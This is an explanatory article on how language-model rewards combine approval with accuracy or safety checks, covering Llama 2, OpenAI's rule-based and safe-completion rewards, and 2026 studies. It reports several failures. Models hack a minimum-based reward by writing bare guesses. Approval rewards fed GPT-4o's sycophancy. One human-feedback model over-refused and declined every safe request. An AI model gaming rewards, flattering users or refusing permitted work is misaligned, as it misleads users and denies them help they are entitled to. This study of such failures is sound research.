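# Rewards that count approval only after an accuracy check passes

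## Two signals, and the ways to combine them

Developers who train language models commonly score answers by how much people like them and by whether they are correct. The two scores often agree, but they differ when a wrong answer is fluent or flattering, or when a correct one is terse and hard to follow. A developer who uses both must then decide which takes priority. One family of reward designs counts approval only if the answer passes a correctness test.

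### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. A language model draws each next piece of text at random from a set of probabilities, so one prompt can yield many answers, and the policy is in effect a probability distribution over them.

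Most rewards blend several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the signals the company takes into account, and explains that their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

A widely used algorithm, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy writes a group of n answers. Each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

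Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / (std(r₁, …, rₙ) + ε)

The standard deviation, std, measures spread, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Aᵢ is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy writes four answers and only one is correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

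If all four answers are correct, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that such groups are common even when the scoring makes no mistakes. Many developers therefore drop prompts that are too easy or too hard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, describes keeping only problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time. Adding an approval score is another solution for the easy prompts, because four correct answers are rarely equally clear and can therefore receive different rewards.

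### Where approval scores come from

An approval score measures how much an answer is liked. It can come directly from people, as a thumbs-up or a mark out of five, or from a second language model acting as judge. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

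To train one, developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and record the choice. The reward model gives each answer a score, s₁ and s₂, and the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between the scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

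The prediction depends only on the gap between two scores, so scores of 5 and 3 give the same prediction as −1 and −3. A raw score therefore has no meaningful zero and no upper limit, and it can easily be negative. This is harmless while approval is the only signal, because GRPO compares answers with each other anyway, but it causes problems when a designer multiplies the score by another number.

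The comparison also doesn't establish that the answer raters choose is correct. As Lambert points out, that answer is often just better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

### What an accuracy check is

An accuracy check, often called a verifier in the literature, is a program or model that classifies an answer as correct or incorrect. Gupta and Joshi distinguish three kinds.

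Answer matching suits mathematics. The model writes its final answer in a marked place, and a program extracts it and compares it with a reference. In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20 and passes if the extracted answer is 77.

For code, the check runs the model's program against unit tests, which are known pairs of input and output. For example, a Fibonacci function should return 55 for the tenth number. The reward is commonly 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

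The third kind is a judging model, which checks whether the answer agrees with a reference. It helps where simple rules fail, as they can when answers are matrices, intervals or piecewise functions. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, gathered 168 cases from such problems in which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, and o3 was right in 94.05% of them.

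All of these checks make mistakes. A false negative is a correct answer that the check rejects, and a false positive is an incorrect answer that it accepts. Most checks test only the final answer, so they accept a right answer reached through bad reasoning. Gupta and Joshi note that this is a false positive only if the designer also wanted valid reasoning. Many prompts have no such check. For example, some explanations of opportunity cost are better than others, but there is no answer key to compare them with.

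### Why accuracy might come first

The reason to keep approval in the reward is that a clear proof and a muddled one both pass an accuracy check if they reach the right result. Approval ranks second because it is an unreliable guide to whether an answer is true.

Part of the problem is noise in human ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of these ratings and found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. These were value judgments, which leave people more room to be unsure than arithmetic does, so the figure does not carry over directly to questions of fact.

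Persuasion is the more serious worry. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with a language model told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the third experiment, the last of five conversations was about the question that the student had answered correctly with most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who never learned during the experiment which answers were correct, an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still talked them out of the right answer 48% of the time. The figure was 38% for an assistant that had been right in all four, and the difference could easily be chance.

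But when students saw the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them only 21% of the time and the accurate one 67%. In an earlier experiment without this feedback, the final questions were the ones students felt least sure about, and on those the two assistants were almost equally persuasive, at 89% and 90%.

In the students' first conversations, on questions they felt confident about, the assistant persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 57% when it argued for the false one. So approval probably carries some information about accuracy, and the least where the rater knows least. The experiments measured whether people adopted an answer, not how they would rate it, and the assistant was told to persuade, unlike a model in ordinary training. But a reward for approval reinforces whatever persuades people, and a rater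 without an answer key is in much the same position as the students who got no feedback.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI responses, cites two findings from 2024 as background. Sharma and colleagues found that people prefer responses that agree with them, and Hosking and colleagues found that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. A model's tendency to flatter and agree is called sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with changes that included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because several things changed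 at once, the episode cannot show how much the clicks alone contributed.

### The combining rules

Developers can keep the two signals apart, for example by training on preferences in one stage and on checkable problems in the next. A combining rule becomes necessary when both signals score the same answer. Write a for the result of the accuracy check, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, and p for the approval score, rescaled for now to lie between 0 and 1. The main rules are:

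- Weighted sum: a + λp, where λ is a fixed weight.
- Gate: p if the check passes, and otherwise a fixed floor, here 0.
- Product: a·p.
- Minimum: min(a, p), the smaller of the two.
- Bands: approval ranks accepted answers within one range and rejected answers within a lower one. With ranges of 0.6 to 1 and 0 to 0.4, the reward is 0.6a + 0.4p.

The table shows the scores of four answers under each rule, with approval set at 0.9 for a liked answer and 0.2 for a disliked one. The weighted sum appears twice, once with a small weight and once with a large one.

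| Answer | a | p | a + 0.5p | a + 2p | Gate, product, minimum | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, liked | 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Right, disliked | 1 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Wrong, liked | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Wrong, disliked | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 |

With λ = 2, the liked wrong answer outscores the disliked right one, 1.8 to 1.4. A wrong answer outscores a right one whenever λ times its lead in approval exceeds 1. If approval stays between 0 and 1, any λ below 1 prevents this. Raw reward-model scores are unbounded, so if the designer adds those instead, no positive λ guarantees that right answers score higher. The banded reward in the table is also a weighted sum, with λ = 2/3 and everything scaled down, but it keeps right answers ahead because it first squeezes approval into a fixed range.

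The gate, the product and the minimum share a column because the check here gives only 0 or 1, but they can give different rewards when the check allows partial credit. For example, if a program passes six of ten tests (a = 0.6) and has an approval score of 0.5, the product is 0.3, the minimum is 0.5, and a gate that requires all ten tests gives 0. If the program improves to nine tests, the product rises to 0.45, but the minimum stays at 0.5 because approval is still the lower score. The minimum prevents a high score on either signal from making up for a low score on the other.

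Multiplying accuracy by a raw approval score causes a different failure, because raw scores can be negative. A right answer with an approval score of −1.5 earns −1.5 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. A gate that gives wrong answers 0 has the same flaw. Designers who multiply or gate therefore need approval scores that cannot fall below the reward for a wrong answer.

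The rules also differ in how they score wrong answers. If the check rejects every answer in a GRPO group, the gate, product and minimum all give those answers identical rewards, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Bands still give them different rewards, but this rewards the policy for wrong answers that win more approval.

### Lexical priority

Under lexical priority, any gain in accuracy outweighs every gain in approval, so approval only breaks ties. Between two single answers, the one with the higher a wins, and if their a is equal, the one with the higher p wins. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

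In the table, the bands and the weighted sum with λ = 0.5 order all four answers this way, but the weighted sum with λ = 2 does not. The gate, the product and the minimum rank right answers by approval and put them above wrong ones, as long as the right answers have some approval, but they leave the wrong answers tied.

Training raises a policy's average reward over many prompts and sampled answers, rather than picking between single answers. A policy's accuracy is also an average, the share of its answers that are correct. Under lexical priority among policies, a policy with 81% of its answers correct would beat one with 80%, however much more people liked the second policy's answers. Even if a reward ranks every right answer above every wrong one, its average may still be higher for the less accurate policy.

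## Switching and summing: Llama 2 and OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Two early attempts to rank one training signal above another were about safety. In 2023 Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with a reward that switched between a helpfulness score and a safety score. In 2024 OpenAI published a method that adds a score for following safety rules to a helpfulness score. Both check whether an answer complies with a content policy, not whether it is true. An answer can comply by refusing, and a short refusal contains no facts to get wrong, so success on safety is little evidence of accuracy. A developer could still use the same formulas for accuracy by replacing the safety score with an accuracy check.

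### Llama 2's switch

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for a single model to do well on both. Both models learned from human comparisons, so the safety score is also a kind of approval score. On Meta's safety test set, the safety model gave the raters' preferred answer the higher score in 64.5% of pairs, and in 94.3% of those where the raters considered one answer significantly better.

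Write h for the helpfulness score and s for the safety score, each between 0 and 1. Meta had tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe answers, and *Llama 2* (2023) gives this rule:

- The reward is s if the prompt is tagged, or if s is below 0.15.
- Otherwise the reward is h.

Helpfulness doesn't count on a tagged prompt. On any other prompt, the rule works much like a gate, except that a failing answer keeps its low safety score instead of getting a fixed minimum score.

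The threshold flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers in the safety test set, though 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. If that detection rate held on untagged prompts, almost half of the unsafe answers there would receive their full helpfulness score.

The switch can also give a flagged answer a higher reward than an unflagged one. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.14. The check flags it, and it gets a reward of 0.14. A safe but useless answer, with s = 0.9 and h = 0.05, gets only 0.05. The reward also jumps at the threshold. An answer with h = 0.9 gets 0.14 when its safety score is 0.14 and 0.9 when its safety score is 0.16. Above the threshold, a higher safety score doesn't increase the reward.

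Meta then applied the logit function, ln(r / (1 − r)), to the result r, which converts the range from 0 to 1 into an unlimited one, and standardized the values. Neither step changes the order of the answers. For example, the logit turns 0.14 into −1.82 and 0.05 into −2.94. Finally, Meta subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty keeps training stable and limits reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores from the reward model but low ones from human evaluators.

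### How OpenAI's rules score an answer

OpenAI used an early form of rule-based rewards for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI gave GPT-4 a written rubric and had it classify answers from the model being trained, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. The classification supplied an extra reward, which OpenAI weighted to "overcome undesired preferences of the RM [reward model]". OpenAI has used rule-based rewards in its safety training since then, including for GPT-4o mini, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

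Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe the full method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. It starts from a policy that assigns each request one of three ideal responses. A request for malware calls for a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A message about self-harm calls for a soft refusal, which is more empathetic. A safe request calls for compliance, even when it sounds alarming.

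The researchers broke these ideals into 21 true/false statements, which they call propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". A second language model, the grader, reads the prompt and the answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true.

Rules then sort answers into classes. In a simplified version for hard refusals, an ideal answer refuses without judging the user, a less good one refuses but judges the user, and an unacceptable one complies. The experiments used five classes, with separate ones for illogical answers and disallowed content. The method multiplies the probabilities of the statements that define each class, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

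Suppose the grader gives a 0.9 probability that an answer refuses, 0.2 that it is judgmental and 0.1 that it complies. The products are:

- Ideal: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648
- Less good: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162
- Unacceptable: 0.1

They add up to 0.91, so the class probabilities are about 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11. Multiplying treats the statements as independent, but they aren't quite, because an answer that refuses a request rarely complies with it.

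The statement probabilities and class probabilities are the features, φ₁ to φ_N. There are 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. Each feature gets a weight w, and the total reward is:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness alone. The method multiplies probabilities to form the classes, but the reward is a weighted sum, not a gate. An answer full of disallowed content still receives its entire helpfulness score, and the rules can only subtract from it.

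### Fitting the weights

The desired order comes from the choice of weights. For each safety prompt, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one answer with the disallowed content. They then chose the weights that minimize a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which answer A should rank above answer B:

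loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(B) − R_total(A))

The loss is zero when A leads by at least 1, and it grows as the lead shrinks or reverses. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

The researchers also penalized large weights as strongly as they could without raising the error rate. OpenAI says it wants the rules to enforce safety preferences without changing the final reward more than necessary, so that the reward model can still guide qualities such as writing style. Lexical priority has a different aim and would require weights so large that helpfulness could never outweigh the rules.

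The table gives an invented example involving a request for malware. The weights add 3 points for a clean refusal and 1 for a judgmental one, and subtract 3 for compliance.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Clumsy malware | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Excellent malware | 7 | −3 | 4 |

If the fitting data contain only the first three answers, those three are ranked correctly. The clean refusal beats the clumsy malware by 2.5, for a loss of zero. The judgmental refusal beats the clumsy malware by only 0.3, for a loss of 0.7, which pushes the weights a little further apart. But the excellent malware outscores all three, because its 6.5-point lead in helpfulness exceeds the 6-point gap between the rule scores. If the data had included that answer, the fit could have widened the gap to 7.5 and restored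 the correct order with a margin of 1. An answer with a helpfulness score above 8 would then overturn the order again.

No choice of weights rules this out, because the helpfulness score, like any raw reward-model score, has no upper limit. Training may also move the policy toward answers of a kind missing from the fitting data.

### How often the sum misranks answers

Before training any policy, Mu and colleagues measured the error rate on held-out prompts as the share of comparisons involving an ideal answer in which a flawed answer scored higher. With their largest grader, the rate was 0.28% for hard refusals, 0.51% for soft refusals and 1.52% for compliance. These rates are for synthetic answers like those used for fitting, not answers from a policy in training. They also exclude comparisons between two flawed answers, such as a rude refusal and a working bomb recipe.

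The result depends heavily on the grader. The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions, and tested graders of four sizes against the labels. Average accuracy on the yes/no statements was 43.78%, 68.05%, 74.84% and 93.63%, from the smallest grader to the largest. With the smallest grader, the combined reward misranked 5.18% of comparisons for hard refusals, 23.23% for soft refusals and 32.67% for compliance.

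Only one of the 21 statements, that the answer "provides a complete and accurate response", concerns truth. The largest grader judged it correctly 82.9% of the time, its lowest score on any statement. Accuracy, unlike an apology, usually can't be judged from the text alone, so a method that depends on easily judged statements would probably work less well as an accuracy check.

### What the experiment found

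The experiment compared three ways of training a model of roughly GPT-4's size. The helpful-only version used no safety data. The human-feedback version added people's ratings, from 1 to 7, of answers to the safety prompts. The rule-based version used the rule score instead of these ratings and also trained on the synthetic ideal answers. The safety set contained about 6,700 conversations. All three versions used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO that uses a second model to estimate the expected reward.

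Researchers on the team then judged answers without knowing which model had written them. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it, so a model can't score well by refusing everything or answering everything. The last column covers answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. An automated grader judged these answers using the same statements as the reward.

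| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 | WildChat answers without unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 | 69.34% |
| Human feedback | 100% | 84.70% | 91.7 | 99.82% |
| Rule-based | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 | 96.03% |

The lead over human feedback is clear and comes from fewer needless refusals. For example, the human-feedback model refused to discuss the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The lead over the helpful-only model, 97.1 to 95.8, could be chance, because the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8. The WildChat results are better evidence that the rules improved safety. On the same prompts, Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, measured a smaller gain, from 85.67% to 95.19%.

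The human-feedback model was a second attempt. The first refused every safe request in the evaluation, even though safety ratings made up just 1% of the reward model's data. Only a third of the rated sets for safe prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The researchers fixed this by adding refusals as bad examples. A rule score avoids the problem because it directly penalizes any needless refusal the policy produces.

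### What the weights change

In the most relevant of their further tests on a smaller model, the researchers replaced the fitted weights with hand-set ones, ranging from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content. In a second version, they multiplied all the hand-set weights by ten.

| Weights | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
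|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

Multiplying the weight on the rules by ten cut unsafe answers from 3.8% to 1.4%, but needless refusals rose from 9.7% to 12.3%. This may be partly because an automatic labeler decided which response each prompt called for. Human labelers disagreed with it on about 10% of the prompts it marked for hard refusal, and on those prompts a heavier weight trains the model more strongly to refuse. Raising the weight on an accuracy check carries the same risk, because the check's mistakes also count for more.

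The style column shows the opposite failure. With the light weights, an ideal refusal scored only two-thirds of a point more than one with minor style faults, and the model almost never learned the ideal style. Differences in helpfulness scores probably outweighed this small bonus.

Adding the rule score to the overcautious reward model from the human-feedback run raised the share of safe requests answered from 75.3% to 91.7%, but lowered the share of answers without unsafe content from 99.3% to 96.2%. Removing the helpfulness score on safety prompts, so that only the rules counted there, barely changed safety (94.1% against 94.5%), but the model answered slightly fewer safe requests. Larger graders also reduced needless refusals with about the same safety.

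### Later sums

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, automated the writing of rules. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 256 pairs of answers with the preferred one marked and asked it to justify the choice. The model then extracted rules from its own reasoning and merged the duplicates. Most of the rules concern quality, such as conciseness and logical flow, though a few touch on accuracy, including one against unsupported extrapolation. During training, a smaller model judges whether an answer meets each rule, and the reward is:

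R_total = 10 × (share of rules met) − 7.5 + reward-model score

A penalty for drifting from the starting model is subtracted from this total. Meeting another tenth of the rules adds as much as one point of reward-model score, so an answer with a high enough reward-model score can still outscore others while breaking most of the rules. The −7.5 keeps the two scores at a similar size but has no effect on training with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average.

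An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way beat GPT-4 Turbo in 21.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that uses a model as judge, after a correction for answer length. The best baseline scored 16.8%. Much of the gain seems to depend on two details, the scaling and the judging model's requirement that answers be concise. Two variants that lacked one or both scored 14.5% and 16.5%. After a second pass through the training data, two of the three baselines got worse while the rule-based model held steady, which suggests less reward hacking, though Wang and Xiong measured this on only 128 examples.

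Developers still use sums for safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) adds up weighted scores that include non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness. Equal weights worked best in its tests. Others have added exceptions that set the reward to zero regardless of the other scores. The reward in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) follows OpenAI's rule-based style, but a model that invents safety rules instead of looking them up gets a final reward of zero. OpenAI's later design, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), gives a fully unsafe answer zero reward however helpful it is.

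## Multiplying helpfulness by safety in GPT-5

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* presents a successor to rule-based rewards that multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores instead of adding them. OpenAI calls this method safe-completion training and used it for its GPT-5 models. As in the earlier designs, the check tests whether a response is safe, not whether it is true.

The method replaced training in which a model either answered a request in full or refused it, depending on how harmful the request looked. Under that training, the model's response was sensitive to wording. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the electrical details of igniting fireworks material from a distance. The older o3 model answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications even for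 the first version, but named the relevant safety standards and offered to draft questions for the supplier.

OpenAI calls requests like this dual-use because the same answer could be used for a fireworks display or an attack. Such requests are common in biology and computer security.

### Direct and indirect helpfulness

Two reward models score each answer to a safety-related prompt:

- Safety, s, runs from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with the content policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline or minor violation falls in between.
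- Helpfulness, h, also runs from 0 to 1.

The reward is their product:

r = h·s

An answer is directly helpful if it does what the user asked. It is indirectly helpful if it supports the user's wider goals and well-being, for example by suggesting a safe alternative or explaining a refusal clearly. The helpfulness model gives one score, which is high if the answer is helpful in either way.

The table uses invented scores for a request that the policy forbids the model to fulfill.

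| Answer | s | h | h·s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If h measured only direct helpfulness, both refusals would score close to zero, about the same as the full instructions, so the reward would give the policy little incentive to refuse. Credit for indirect helpfulness lets the policy earn a high reward without breaking the rules. The closest equivalent for accuracy would be credit for an honest "I don't know".

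OpenAI changed two other parts of its safety training at the same time. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior. The old policy was based mostly on whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, while the new one is based on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. It should still refuse if the user states an intent to cause harm.

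### What OpenAI's comparisons found

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares two pairs of models. OpenAI trained the controlled pair with a recipe like that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and varied only the type of safety training. The production pair is o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These two models also differ in many other ways, including general ability.

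The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, two-thirds of them about illicit behavior, and each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by the user's apparent intent and labeled each answer safe or unsafe. It also rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, and the average helpfulness scores include only safe answers. The table compares the safe-completion model with the refusal-trained one.

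| Intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, production pair | Helpfulness, production pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1.0 higher | 10 points higher | Higher |

The controlled model was slightly less safe than its refusal-trained counterpart on malicious prompts about illicit behavior, though OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably minor.

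The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts partly reflects the rating scale. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal that teaches the user something about safety scores 2, and one that offers helpful alternatives can score 3. The new reward favors the same behavior, so a model trained on it should score higher on this scale even if users don't find the alternatives useful.

Human ratings are better evidence on that point. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names.

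| Pair | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| Production | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Production | Safe-completion (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties on helpfulness. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when OpenAI asked them to weigh safety and helpfulness together. They gave the lowest of four ratings, clearly unsafe, to a smaller share of these models' answers. That share was a third lower than the other model's in the controlled pair and half as large in the production pair.

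When the safe-completion models gave unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A graded safety score could produce this effect, because it penalizes a minor violation less than a serious one, while a yes/no check gives both a zero.

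These results don't isolate the effect of multiplying. Even the two models in the controlled comparison differed in their fine-tuning examples and in what the reward counted as helpful. OpenAI reports no run that combined the same two scores with a weighted sum or a gate instead. The results therefore support the training method as a whole, and multiplying might account for much or little of the gain.

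### When a vague answer is still unsafe

A score that multiplies helpfulness by safety also depends on how well the safety model recognizes harm. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. Their main score multiplies helpfulness by a yes/no safety label. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, had the highest average at 0.56, compared with 0.42 across all the models. It had also written the test prompts, which may have given it an advantage.

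The researchers sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. Across the models, their grader judged 58% of high-level answers on the original topic unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. An answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal which weak points to look for. The grader judged only 19% of answers unsafe when they turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with it.

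OpenAI trains its models to give three kinds of response, including high-level answers. If the safety model treats a lack of detail as proof of safety, a harmful overview can get both a high s and a high h, and their product will reinforce it. Small changes in wording also affected whether answers were safe. When Uppaal and colleagues tried five phrasings of each dual-use prompt, the models answered all five safely only 53% of the time. In 25% of cases, they answered some phrasings safely and others unsafely.

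### What a graded check allows

With a graded check, unlike a yes/no one, extra helpfulness can make up for a partial failure:

| Answer | s | h | h·s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline but very helpful | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Fully safe but less helpful | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The borderline answer gets the higher reward because multiplying the scores lets an answer lose half its safety score and still gain overall if its helpfulness more than doubles. If the safety score s measured accuracy instead, an answer with half its claims wrong could get a higher reward than a fully correct one that people liked less. OpenAI limits the problem by giving severe and definite violations a score of zero, so only borderline and minor violations can gain reward this way.

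A designer can make the trade less favorable by raising the check's score to a power. With s²·h, the borderline answer gets 0.25, less than the fully safe answer's 0.40. But an answer with s = 0.9 and h = 0.5 gets 0.405, which is still higher. A higher power would reverse that result, but some answer with s closer to 1 would then win. To rule out the trade, the designer needs a threshold below which helpfulness doesn't count, which turns the graded check back into a yes/no one.

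*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) uses accuracy as a graded multiplier. Its reward separates what it calls bottom-line constraints, such as factual consistency, from ordinary qualities. A weighted average combines the ordinary qualities, and a smoothed geometric mean combines the bottom-line scores. A geometric mean multiplies scores together and takes a root, so one low score pulls the result down sharply. The simple average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, but their geometric mean is 0.3. Improvements in the ordinary qualities therefore raise the reward substantially only when the bottom-line scores are high. The design addresses a problem with simple sums, which tend to let a model collect easy points, such as those for length, at the expense of factual consistency. The multiplier reduces the gain from doing this, though a small loss of consistency can still raise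 the total reward if the other qualities improve enough.

### Taking the minimum instead

Another way to stop one score from making up for the other is to use the lower of the two as the reward. With a yes/no check, the minimum equals the product, because both give zero for a failing answer and h for a passing one. With a graded check they can rank answers differently:

| Answer | s | h | Product | Minimum |
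|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| Fully safe | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The product slightly favors the fully safe answer, while the minimum clearly favors the balanced one.

The two rules also reward different improvements. Raising either score of the balanced answer by 0.1 adds 0.07 to the product but nothing to the minimum, which rises only if both scores do. The fully safe answer can improve only in helpfulness, and raising that score by 0.1 adds 0.1 under both rules. In general, the product rewards improving either score, but rewards improving the lower one more, while the minimum rewards improving only the lower one.

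The minimum doesn't penalize a loss of safety until safety becomes the lower score, which is a serious weakness if safety or accuracy is supposed to come first. Suppose the fully safe answer's safety score falls from 1.0 to 0.6 while its helpfulness stays at 0.5. The product drops from 0.50 to 0.30, but the minimum stays at 0.5. If helpfulness then rises to 0.6, the minimum rises to 0.6 as well, so the policy earns more reward for a less safe answer than it did at the start. Neither formula favors safety over helpfulness, since swapping s and h never changes the reward.

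The minimum also requires the two scores to be on comparable scales. If one answer has s = 0.6 and h = 0.8, and another has s = 0.5 and h = 1.0, the minimum favors the first, 0.6 to 0.5. But if a stricter grader halves every helpfulness score, the minimum favors the second, 0.5 to 0.4. The product favors the second before and after the change, since halving every h halves every reward and keeps their order.

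### When a correct answer earns nothing

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward equal to the minimum of two scores, one for correctness and one for a second quality. In one experiment, a math answer scored 1 for correctness if its final result was right, and 1 for brevity if it was shorter than 200 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was both correct and short, and 0 otherwise.

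The researchers compared this with training on correctness alone and with their own rule, Trust-Anchored Gating. That rule gives a wrong answer 0, a correct but long answer 0.5, and a correct and short answer 1. In the notation used earlier, with p now standing for brevity and λ set to 1, the reward is:

r = a(1 + λp) / (1 + λ)

The table shows results for two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. "Solved" is the share of test problems the model got right in at least one of four attempts.

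| Model and reward | Solved | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before training | 14.0% | 479 | 0.6% |
| 1.7B, correctness alone | 48.1% | 328 | 4.3% |
| 1.7B, minimum | 14.2% | 9 | 12.5% |
| 1.7B, Trust-Anchored Gating | 45.3% | 220 | 16.4% |
| 4B, before training | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| 4B, correctness alone | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| 4B, minimum | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
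| 4B, Trust-Anchored Gating | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

With the minimum, both models stopped working through the problems and wrote bare guesses of about nine tokens. A guess was occasionally right and earned 1, while a careful solution that ran past 200 tokens earned nothing.

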